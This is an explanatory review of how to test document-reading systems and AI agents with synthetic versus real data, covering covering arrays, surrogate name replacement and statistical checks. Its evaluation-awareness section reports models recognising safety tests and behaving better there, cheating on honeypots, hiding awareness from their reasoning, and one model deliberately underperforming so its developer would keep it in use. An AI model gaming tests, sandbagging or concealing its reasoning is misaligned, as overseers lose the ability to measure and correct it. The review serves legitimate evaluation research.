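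Programmed damage did show which types of system are most fragile. Parsers that work in several stages lost the most on average from both programmed damage (5.17 points) and real capture (14.23). Specialised parsers that read the page in one step lost 4.14 and 12.99, and general models lost 1.84 and 9.30. But a developer can't estimate the loss from real capture by multiplying the programmed loss by a fixed number, because the ratio ranges from about 2.8 for the multi-stage parsers to 5.1 for the general models.

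Some models don't fit the pattern. Claude Opus 5 lost more points from programmed damage than from real capture. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 1.94 points higher on real captures than on clean pages, which is another reason not to treat a clean score as an upper bound.

The averages also depend on how the test was built. The program ran at a moderate setting, and a stronger one would presumably have hurt the models' performance more. The two damaged versions also cover different conditions, since the program imitates faxes and aged paper while the real captures mostly involve phones and screens. The study therefore compares two mixtures of damage and can't show how well a simulated crease matches a real one. A fairer comparison would start with a photograph of a creased page and adjust the program until its version looked the same.

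Two reviewers identified 83 real captures (5.6%) whose text they couldn't reliably check, mostly long pages that had become too small to read. Leaving these out raised the real-capture scores by an average of 2.3 points for the 51 models rechecked. That would reduce the average loss to about 9 points, still nearly three times the loss from programmed damage. No model moved more than two places in the ranking.

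For many uses, an unreadable page is a reason to ask for another photo. Wang and colleagues had unreadable photos retaken before the test, as did *Real5-OmniDocBench*, so neither study shows what a system does when it receives one. PureDocBench kept them but scored the output against the full text of the page, so a system that reported an emergency phone number as unreadable would get no credit for doing so, even though inventing a number would be far more dangerous.

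## Does it matter if the tested model can tell that a document is fake?

A name detector should behave the same in a test as in real use, but an AI agent might not. Safety tests often give an agent invented files, such as a mailbox, memos and a customer database, and record whether it does something harmful, like leaking a secret or lying to its employer. A capable model may notice that the files are fake, conclude that it is in a test, and behave better than it would in real use.

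Templates and fake-data libraries can leave many clues that a document is fake, such as Faker's example.com email addresses. The people may have stock names and work for placeholder companies. An invented mailbox may also contain only the emails needed for the test scenario, without the newsletters and lunch invitations that fill a real one.

Recognition makes a test misleading only if the model recognises tests more often than it mistakes real tasks for tests, and also behaves differently when it does. If the test is otherwise like real use:

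> rate of misbehaviour in use − rate in the test = (share of tests it recognises − share of real tasks it takes for tests) × (rate when it believes the task is real − rate when it believes it is a test)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the tasks it classifies as real and 2% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests, it will misbehave in 5.6% of tests and 19.1% of real tasks. But if it misbehaves 20% of the time in both cases, testing will give the right rate even if the model recognises every test.

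### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may be able to identify a test when asked, yet never mention during the test that it might be in one. It may also mention this and behave no differently. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* distinguishes noticing a test from acting strategically because of it, which it calls "evaluation gaming".

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured in several ways whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognized that it was being tested. In one method, taken from Needham and colleagues' *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025), a fresh copy of the model reads a whole transcript and classifies it as real use or a test. They also used a model to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether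 a model behaves as its developers intend. They searched separately for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about oversight.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covert misbehaviour) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating to get a high score | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
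| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The first column doesn't show that GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every test while taking it. The classifier had the complete transcript, and the question's wording revealed that a test was possible. It also relied largely on crude formatting clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Williams and colleagues didn't vary names or companies separately, so their results don't show how much an invented company would help identify a test in a task that otherwise looks natural.

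The 26.80% rate for scheming combines 15 tests, but one of them, "Sabotage safety eval", supplied about 60% of the transcripts and about 97% of the mentions. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 43.68% of its runs on that test, perhaps because the task itself concerns a safety evaluation. On the other 14 tests combined, the rate was about 1.8%.

Two of those 14 appear to involve reading documents, one with questions about literature and the other with a long document to verify. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 99.66% of their transcripts as tests. Yet in about 300 runs of each, the searches found no mention of a test and no reasoning about oversight. GPT-5.2 may not have noticed that it was being tested, or may have noticed without writing it down. So the lack of any mention of a test in a model's reasoning doesn't prove that the documents looked real to it.

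### What developers report about newer models

Some models have openly identified a test in their replies to testers. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a reply from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to safety researchers: "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

Anthropic has also withheld test results because a model recognised the test. Willison (2025) quotes its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes a set of invented scenarios meant to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. In all three, Haiku often said it was being tested. Because the set consisted of many similar variants of three stories, Anthropic expected that Haiku also recognised the test in runs where it didn't say so. This is a severe form of the clustering problem with templates, because once a model recognises the story, more variants add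 almost no information about how it would behave in real life.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had similar trouble with Claude Opus 4.6. According to an Anthropic report quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned testing so often that Apollo didn't think the results were much evidence either way.

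Recognition can increase within a single training run. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn found that the recognition rate rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions of an experimental model (*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, 2025). Forkast reports that Apollo also found signs of recognition in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at high reasoning effort. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of recognition than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own tests. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly, but they all point towards more recognition.

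### Does recognition change what models do?

A model can recognise tests more often without behaving very differently. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 describes much more unprompted recognition of tests than in earlier models, and the model's internal representations (the numbers it computes while processing text) largely separated tests from real use. But Anthropic had seen "only modest behavioral effects".

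To measure the effect of test awareness, researchers have to vary it while keeping the task the same. Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. This is what one would expect if tests make models look safer than they are.

The clearest figures come from a small experiment with two recent Claude models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave each model a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

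| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Telling Fable 5.1 about the test made little difference, so recognition probably wouldn't have distorted its result much, but it could distort Fable 5.2's result a lot. Even the 34% may be too low, because the model may have recognised the honeypot in some runs without the extra line. If it recognised the honeypot in half of those runs and cheated in 7% of that half, it must have cheated in 61% of the other half.

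peralice calls the work "very tentative", and this comparison uses only one honeypot. The line may also have worked partly as a warning. A developer could check this with a different line, such as "A colleague will review your work", that discourages cheating without mentioning a benchmark.

On peralice's wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and another Claude model, Opus 5.5, about 30%. But Fable also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had weaknesses. Overall, peralice's impression was that the two models lied and exploited weak scoring about equally often, and that the difference was mainly that Fable avoided the recognisable traps.

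Some models also misbehave in tests they have recognised. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview from 2026, describes Apollo's tests of Meta's Muse Spark. The model called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" but still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed so that its developer would keep it in use. The overview also reports that another model, Mythos, recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without any trace in its written reasoning. Researchers discovered this only by examining the model's internal workings.

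### Making invented scenarios more realistic

One remedy is to rewrite test prompts to look more like real use. *StealthEval* first uses a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal numbers, to place each prompt on a scale from "test-like" to "deploy-like". A language model then rewrites the prompt, and the researchers compare the tested model's behaviour on the two versions.

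Rewriting the prompt is more relevant to invented documents than adding a line about a benchmark, because it changes the wording of the prompt itself. But it can also change how difficult the task is or how strong the temptation is. If an agent leaks a secret more often after a rewrite, the reason may be that the new version makes the secret look less important. A cleaner experiment would keep every instruction and fact the same and change only the names, companies and irrelevant emails.

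For agents, the files are only part of the problem, because the tools have to respond realistically too. When an agent opens a folder or searches a website, something has to return a result. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had an LLM imitate the tools in replays of about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its programming agent. They gave this simulator four kinds of help:

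- the original conversation, including what the tools had returned at the time
- a copy of the program code as it stood when the task began
- a database of past tool requests and responses
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

In a test of the simulator's realism, GPT-5.4 saw two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds of help. A rate of 50% would mean that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell them apart.

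This is a strong result, but it depends on the judge. The simulator was also GPT-5.4, and the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator's and the judge's prompts against each other. A different model might notice something this judge missed. The simulator also had real conversations and code to copy from, which a developer who invents a whole company doesn't have.

### Replaying real conversations

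Another remedy is to use real inputs. OpenAI described tests built from past ChatGPT conversations in a December 2025 post by Williams, Raymond and Carroll, and Williams and colleagues extended the work in 2026. The method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Software removes account details and identifying information from recent conversations, and the researchers draw a random sample of users' messages.
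2. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old model's reply.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. Another model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and looks for new ones. The share of replies with each kind is the predicted rate.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

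Because people really wrote these messages, the new model has few clues that it is in a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. That comparison used GPT-5.2 to continue its own past conversations, however. A new model would find earlier replies in an older model's style, which might be a clue. The GPT-5.4 results include a small check on this, in the last row of the following table. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies:

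| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misstating what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating things its own reasoning rejects | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Mentioning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

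GPT-5.4 mentioned tests about as rarely in the replays as in real use, so the older model's replies don't seem to have aroused much suspicion.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across several releases, half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The real rate was 21 times the predicted one, mainly because OpenAI ran the replays on different software from the one that serves users. With matching software, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. So a test with real inputs can still give wrong results if the tools around them aren't realistic.

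Williams and colleagues also compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts missed involved extremist content. The difficult prompts led no model to produce such content, so they couldn't show a change in its rate.

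The replays did less well against a much simpler method, which was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the replays would be more accurate, but by their chosen measure they weren't. The replays were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but made large errors on a few. They did better on the behaviours whose rates had changed a lot, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about, and were closer for 8 of those 11.

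OpenAI also revised its forecasts after releasing GPT-5.4. It had registered a first set before the release, then improved the software and registered a new set. Although nobody on the team had looked at the real rates by then, OpenAI couldn't have used the revised forecasts to decide whether to release the model.

### What past conversations can't cover

The biggest gap for tests of document-reading systems is that Williams and colleagues excluded every conversation with an attached file, because their software couldn't process them. The accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would predict errors on uploaded contracts or scanned invoices. They also excluded business accounts, where many such documents would be.

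The method can also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Oversampling risky conversations and then reweighting could lower that limit.

Past conversations also can't show how people will use a tool that doesn't exist yet. If a new model can send emails and the old one couldn't, users will rarely have asked the old one to send an email, and no past conversation will show what happens after the model sends one.

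Outsiders also lack access to the conversations, which are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried replacing them with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. Williams and colleagues report that predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, which is still useful for a rough estimate. But for the six behaviours most closely tied to work with tools, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about 3% of the sample contains only a greeting.

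Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in entirely invented conversations. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order (Kendall's tau of 0.93). This close agreement is surprising because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour such as deception, while WildChat contains mostly everyday requests.

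Invented conversations may not rank models as well as real use does. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mainly reflect a model's general quality. Newer models also tended to do better on both, which alone would produce much of the agreement between the two. The researchers could compare WildChat with real rates for OpenAI's own models, and there the average Spearman correlation for individual behaviours was only 0.57.

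### What an artificial test can still show

A developer can test whether an agent would blackmail someone by inventing a mailbox that gives it the opportunity, which may not arise in a sample of ordinary chats. If the agent sends a threat, the developer learns that the model is capable of blackmail, even if no real executive's mailbox has ever contained such emails. OpenAI also considers artificial tests better than replayed chats for harms that are rare but severe.

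A model that recognises an obviously invented plot might treat it as fiction and play the villain, in which case any threat it sends would be a false failure. The developer can look for signs of this in the model's reasoning and repeat the test with more believable files. If the model still sends the threat, the artificial details are a less likely explanation.

The scenario for such a test can come from a real incident. After a long-running model misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI turned the failures it observed into new tests. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. OpenAI also rebuilt its monitoring, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the tests.

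Good behaviour in an artificial test is much harder to interpret. Six days after publishing its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider it alongside the evidence that the model recognised the tests. If a model recognises every test, any number of clean runs will show only how it behaves when it detects one.

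## How can an evaluator keep control and still check against real documents?

Some designs combine the control of a template with the variety of model-written text. A developer can plan the properties of each document and have a language model write it, or keep the wording of real documents and change only the names. Either way, the developer still needs to check the results against real documents, and even 100 real documents can reveal a lot.

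### Planning documents so that every pair of properties occurs

Suppose a developer wants to vary three properties: whether a document is a letter or a form, whether it uses full names or initials, and whether the writing is tidy or messy. There are eight combinations, but four documents are enough to include every pair of values:

| Document | Layout | Names | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letter | Full | Tidy |
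| 2 | Letter | Initials | Messy |
| 3 | Form | Full | Messy |
| 4 | Form | Initials | Tidy |

This is a small covering array. Document 2 can reveal that a detector misses initials in messy writing, but none of the four documents can reveal that it misses them only in messy forms, because no document combines all three values: initials, messy writing and a form.

The method assumes that most failures need only a few conditions, as *TestifAI* (2026) points out. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give some evidence for this from ordinary software. In one NASA application, single values triggered 67% of the failures, and testing every pair of values would have triggered 93%. But they warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% or more of a program's faults.

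Pairs may be a weaker guide for AI systems. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gave models damaged photographs together with misspelled or badly typed questions. It used five kinds of image damage and five kinds of text damage, each at four strengths, for 400 combinations per question. Of the questions that two small Qwen models answered correctly under each change alone, 26–29% were answered incorrectly under at least one combination. A covering array of 25 combinations found 53–57% of these vulnerable questions, while 25 tests at maximum strength found 65–68%. Choosing the 25 combinations from other models' past failures worked best, finding about 80%. A covering array is therefore most useful when the developer doesn't know where the system is weak.

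### Nine properties and 25 languages

*REDACT* uses a covering array to plan a test of personal data detectors. The plan controls nine properties:

| Property | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 12 | Healthcare, insurance |
| Format | 7 | Email, chat, log entry |
| Difficulty | 3 | Easy, medium, hard |
| Length | 4 | From 50 to 4,000 tokens |
| Density of personal data | 3 | Low, medium, high |
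| Mixing of languages | 3 | None, light, heavy |
| Main language | 25 | Hindi, Finnish |
| Distance between items | 3 | Far apart, close, tightly packed |
| Items that appear together | 16 | Contact card, patient header, none |

Including every combination once would take 10,886,400 records. The published set has 13,427, but it contains 98.2% of the possible pairs. The researchers lost the rest when they removed faulty and repetitive records.

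An LLM writes each record from one row of the plan. A row might specify a hard, medium-length chat about healthcare in Hindi, with a little English mixed in and the patient's details packed tightly together. The LLM also lists the personal data it included, and a program finds each item in the text and records its position. Two people checked 510 of the labels and agreed with the type given for 99.1% of them.

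The covering array guarantees that some record combines "hard" with "Hindi", but the LLM's output determines what a hard Hindi record looks like. The researchers also compiled 4,127 ways of writing different types of personal data, such as national formats for identity numbers, but only 51.9% of them appear in the published records.

Each label also records how fully the text gives the item. A complete mention might be "John Smith" and a partial one "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an account number. On a sample of 1,000 records, Presidio found 23% of the complete mentions but only 2% of the partial ones. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial mentions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Presidio scored low on complete mentions partly because the test covers 51 types of data, many of which it almost never finds. Its score on partial mentions points to a more specific weakness, which matters because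 real letters often contain initials and shortened numbers.

Presidio also found 7% of the "obfuscated" mentions, but this figure is hard to interpret because the category includes both masks such as "[NAME]" and names garbled by text-recognition errors. Only the garbled names can reveal someone's name if missed, because a reader could guess the original from a string like "J0hn Srnith".

*REDACT* still lacks a comparison with real data, mainly because public collections of real text are much narrower. One of the most suitable covers only English legal documents and four categories. The program can write several versions of a record that keep the same personal data and change one property. Comparing results across these versions would show, for example, how much the format alone matters, but the researchers have left this experiment for later.

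### Real reports with invented names

Surrogate replacement keeps the wording, layout and mix of real documents, so the main remaining question is whether the replaced values change the result. Prakash, Attias and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Performance of Radiology Report De-identification with Large-Scale Training*, offer a partial answer. They trained a detector on reports from Stanford and tested it on 1,023 from the University of Pennsylvania, where radiologists had marked the personal data. A program then replaced everything the detector had found with invented values, and the detector processed the reports again. The researchers repeated the replacement 50 times and averaged the scores:

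| Type | Tokens in the originals | F1, original values | F1, replaced values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 5,028 | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Health worker | 760 | 0.956 | 0.947 |
| Hospital | 229 | 0.892 | 0.789 |
| Identity number | 164 | 0.970 | 0.860 |
| Vendor or software | 117 | 0.724 | 0.826 |
| Patient | 63 | 0.959 | 0.969 |
| Phone number | 25 | 0.877 | 0.973 |
| All | 6,386 | 0.973 | 0.959 |

The overall scores differ by only 1.4 points, but dates make up 79% of the tokens. Scores for hospitals and identity numbers fell by about 10 points, and scores for vendors and phone numbers rose by about as much.

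The comparison does not isolate the effect of replacing the values, because the answer key changed too. The key was the radiologists' labels for the original reports and the detector's own findings for the replaced ones. If the detector overlooked a hospital in an original report, that counted as a miss. The program then left the hospital in the text without a label, so overlooking it again did not count as a miss. If the detector mistook an ordinary phrase for a vendor, the program replaced the phrase with an invented vendor and labelled it, so flagging it again counted as correct. This may be one reason the score for vendors rose.

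The researchers also tested services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but only on replaced reports, so the study can't show whether the ranking would be the same on the originals. The services scored between 0.632 and 0.754, against 0.960 for the researchers' detector. The answer key came from that detector, so the gap is weak evidence that it is better.

Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*. They counted how many of the same 5,273 labelled items each of 11 detectors found before and after replacement. Average recall fell from 75.9% to 74.7%. The change for individual detectors ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 2.8, so a small average effect doesn't guarantee a small effect on any one detector. The researchers work for the company that sells the replacement software. Their texts were also public or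 synthetic, so many of the values they replaced were themselves invented.

Bao and colleagues also replaced the same items with values from Faker. Presidio found 75.9% of the originals and 78.9% of the Faker values, and the two other detectors with published overall figures also did better with Faker. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because Faker's values are in unusually standard forms. In *Mind the Gap*, however, Faker's invented town names seemed to be harder to detect, so the effect depends on the type of value.

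Their results also show a problem with letting software choose the items to replace. The detectors found 75.9% of the items that the software had replaced but only 59.3% of those it had not replaced. A test that counts only the replaced items will therefore tend to leave out items that are harder to detect.

Human reviewers can find the harder items. In *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026), two people reviewed each of 1,381 real Stanford notes, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. But both reviewers started from an LLM's suggestions, so they could have overlooked the same item.

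To keep the notes coherent, Posada and colleagues also shifted all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, which preserved the time between visits. They left ages up to 89 unchanged. Coherence matters if a test covers more than detection. When Bao and colleagues replaced ages with random ones from Faker, models became 14 to 23 points less accurate at identifying a patient's age group.

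### What can still identify someone

The most obvious danger is failing to replace a real value. The radiology detector's recall of 97.4% implies that it missed up to about 166 tokens, including perhaps five from patients' names. Unless someone removed them separately, these tokens were still in the reports sent to the cloud services.

In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in 1,000 tutoring sessions from a company that had already removed personal data. An LLM, using instructions the researchers had refined on a sample, found 201 messages that still contained personal data. Most of the missed items were names, often in informal greetings such as "hey olivia".

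One missed name can be easy to spot. Suppose a letter mentions Margaret Boehm five times and the program replaces four of the mentions with Susan Hale. A reader will notice that the fifth is different and may guess that it is real. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) compared using the same replacement throughout with choosing a new name at random for each mention, and with a compromise between the two. *BRATsynthetic* (2022) explains that a missed name is harder to recognise among several different ones. But the letter then no longer seems to be about one person, so it would not work as a test of whether a system can follow who is who.

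Replacing every name may not be enough to hide a person's identity. *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* describes details, such as ages, dates and places, that can identify someone when combined. A note about a rare injury at a named local event might identify the patient without including their name. Documents with replaced values may therefore need the same access restrictions as the originals.

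### Checking a synthetic test with 100 real letters

Suppose an insurer masks names in letters before sending them to an outside AI system. A letter counts as a failure if any name stays visible. The insurer's synthetic test has 1,000 letters of each of the three types in the earlier example. Reweighting the results by each type's share of real letters gives a predicted failure rate of 4.95%.

To check this, the insurer draws 100 real letters at random from the past year. A sample of convenient letters, or of letters that caused complaints, would not give the rate in normal use. Two people mark the names separately, without seeing the detector's output, and a third settles any disagreements. The results might be:

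| Type | Synthetic failure rate | Real letters | Real failures | 95% interval for the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.5% | 70 | 0 | 0% to 5.1% |
| Scanned | 8% | 20 | 5 | 8.7% to 49.1% |
| Shorthand | 30% | 10 | 0 | 0% to 30.8% |
| All | 4.95% | 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |

The overall rates are almost identical, but probably by coincidence. The synthetic scans seem too easy, and the synthetic shorthand may be too hard. These errors cancel out with the current mix of letters, but if more customers started sending scans, the prediction would be far too low. The evidence for each type is limited, and making three comparisons raises the chance that one will look wrong by accident. The insurer should label more real scans and shorthand notes before changing the generator.

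Five failures in 100 letters would be good evidence against a synthetic test that predicted a 1% failure rate, since that rate would produce five or more failures only about 0.3% of the time. But the same result would be consistent with a true rate of either 3% or 9%. To estimate a rate near 5% to within two points, the insurer would need about 460 letters. If none of the 100 letters had failed, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three.

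A sample of 100 is better at revealing missing document types. If 3% of all letters have handwritten corrections, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. For a type that makes up 0.1% of letters, the chance is about 10%.

The insurer can also use the sample to compare two detectors, but only the letters on which exactly one detector fails help show which is better. Suppose detector A alone fails on two letters and detector B alone fails on six. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 29% of the time, so the insurer couldn't confidently choose A.

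Here too, the intervals should be wider if the data are clustered, either because many letters come from the same sender or because the insurer counts individual names instead of letters. Bao and colleagues and Posada and colleagues account for this clustering by resampling whole documents, and Zhou and colleagues by resampling whole tutoring sessions.

### Finding out why the results differ

A classifier trained to tell real letters from synthetic ones can suggest what to fix. The insurer could train one on 50 real and 50 synthetic letters and test it on the other 50 real letters and 50 new synthetic ones. As in Presidio's procedure, all the letters made from one template should go in either the training set or the test set. Guessing would give an accuracy above 58% on the test set only about one time in twenty.

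If the classifier succeeds, the insurer should look at which features it used to identify the synthetic letters. Suppose the real scans are slightly crooked and the synthetic ones are perfectly straight. The insurer can rotate the synthetic scans slightly and run the detector again. If the failure rate rises from 8% to 20%, the test with straight pages missed failures that crooked pages cause. If it stays at 8%, this difference doesn't matter for this detector, even though the classifier could use it to identify synthetic letters.

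Once the insurer has used the 100 real letters to improve the generator, it can't use them as an independent check of the improvement. For that, it needs a new sample or some letters it set aside at the start.

Someone else should also write a second generator, working from a description of the insurer's letters without seeing the existing templates or the detector's errors. If the detector fails on 2% of scans from one generator and 12% from the other, the insurer shouldn't trust either number until it has examined the difference. Beskorovainyi's engine, for example, lost most of its lead on documents from another company's generator. For *REDACT*, four people separately listed ways of writing personal data, and the researchers kept every suggestion. This probably left fewer gaps in the list, but all four used the same LLM for help, so they may have missed some of the same things.

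Once the detector is in use, the insurer can count how many of its failures the synthetic test would have caught. Suppose staff report 40 letters with visible names over six months. For each one, the insurer looks for synthetic letters with the same trigger, such as a name in a table, and checks whether the detector failed on any of them. If it finds such a failure for 26 of the 40 letters, the test would have caught 65% of the reported failures, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 79%. The insurer can use the other 14 letters to decide which templates to add.

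Reported failures aren't a random sample, because staff are more likely to notice a name at the top of a letter than one in a footnote. So the insurer should also check some letters that nobody has complained about.

### Combining a few human labels with many cheap ones

Labelling 460 letters may be too expensive. An LLM can check thousands for visible names at little cost, but its mistakes would bias the result. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct that bias. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the estimate of an average, which in words is:

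> estimate = average LLM label on letters without human labels + average of (human label − LLM label) on letters with both

Suppose the LLM flags a visible name in 5.6% of 5,000 real letters. People found a visible name in five of the 100 letters they labelled. The LLM flags those five and one more, so it overstates the rate in this sample by one percentage point. Subtracting that from 5.6% gives a corrected estimate of 4.6%.

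The standard error is about 1.0 points, compared with 2.2 for the human labels alone. Without the LLM, the insurer would need about 430 human labels to get the same precision. But this gain depends on the LLM being accurate. If it had wrongly reported four letters instead of one, the standard error would have been about 2.0, hardly better than with the human labels alone. With so few disagreements, the standard error is itself uncertain.

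If an LLM labels poorly, its labels can make the estimate less precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) therefore includes a weight that reduces the labels' influence when they aren't informative. The estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the LLM's labels are biased.

Song and colleagues list three assumptions:

- The letters with and without human labels come from the same population. If people labelled only the easy letters, the correction would be wrong for the others.
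- The developer trained or adjusted the LLM without using the 100 labelled letters. Otherwise its errors on those letters would look too small.
- The LLM has the information it needs for every letter, including those without human labels.

The 5,000 unlabelled letters must also be real. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024), an early application of the method to testing models, combines human labels with synthetic labels on real inputs. Synthetic letters come from a different population, so they can't simply replace the real unlabelled ones. Adding them to the real sample doesn't work either. Suppose 5 of 100 real letters fail and 200 of 10,000 synthetic ones do. The combined rate is 2.03%, which depends almost entirely on how the generator works. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) warns that treating the two kinds of data alike can lead to biased conclusions.

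*Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (Byun, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use synthetic texts alongside real ones. An LLM writes each synthetic text from one particular real text, so the method can measure how closely the results on the two are related. The synthetic texts make the estimate more precise when those results are closely related. If the results are unrelated, the method relies on the real labels, and with a large enough sample the synthetic texts don't make the estimate worse.

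### When the developer can't see any real documents

The owner of the documents may still be able to run the test. A hospital's staff could label 100 notes, run the detector on the hospital's own computers and send the developer only a count of each type of failure. This gives the developer the same kind of table as in the insurer's example. The developer can't inspect the failures, but the staff can describe them, for instance by saying that most involved names in tables.

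Sometimes the owner can share documents after removing the personal data. Zhou and colleagues, who never saw the original tutoring sessions, had an LLM infer from context what had been removed and fill each gap with a plausible invented value. In the resulting test, Presidio wrongly marked 3,386 items as dates, mainly because fractions and other mathematical expressions can look like dates. Ordinary letter templates would probably miss this failure. The answer key is less certain than one made by people, since the researchers reviewed the LLM's output on only 100 of the 1,000 sessions.

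If even this is impossible, the developer may have evidence from earlier work. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) estimates the likely error of a synthetic result from past tasks that had both real and synthetic data. Suppose the developer has tested detectors for nine other insurers, and the synthetic failure rate was never more than five percentage points from the real one. For a tenth insurer, the synthetic test gives a 95% interval of 4% to 6%. Widening this by five points in each direction gives 0% to 11%.

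If the tenth insurer is like a random draw from the same group, its gap has a 90% chance of being no larger than the largest of the other nine. Allowing for both sources of error, the wider interval has at least an 85% chance of containing the true rate. The full method also allows for uncertainty in the earlier gaps. Tan and Zrnic tested the method on opinion surveys with answers written by an LLM. The intervals based only on the synthetic answers were too narrow and badly off target, while the wider ones contained the true values about as often as intended.

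The guarantee depends on the new client being similar to the earlier ones. Results from nine insurers would be weak evidence about a hospital, and insurers that agree to share letters may have tidier records than those that refuse. Tan and Zrnic note that an evaluator with no real documents and no comparable past work cannot infer a real rate from synthetic data without assuming how the two are related. The developer can still report which synthetic documents made the detector fail and what triggered each failure, so the hospital's staff can look for the same conditions in their own notes.
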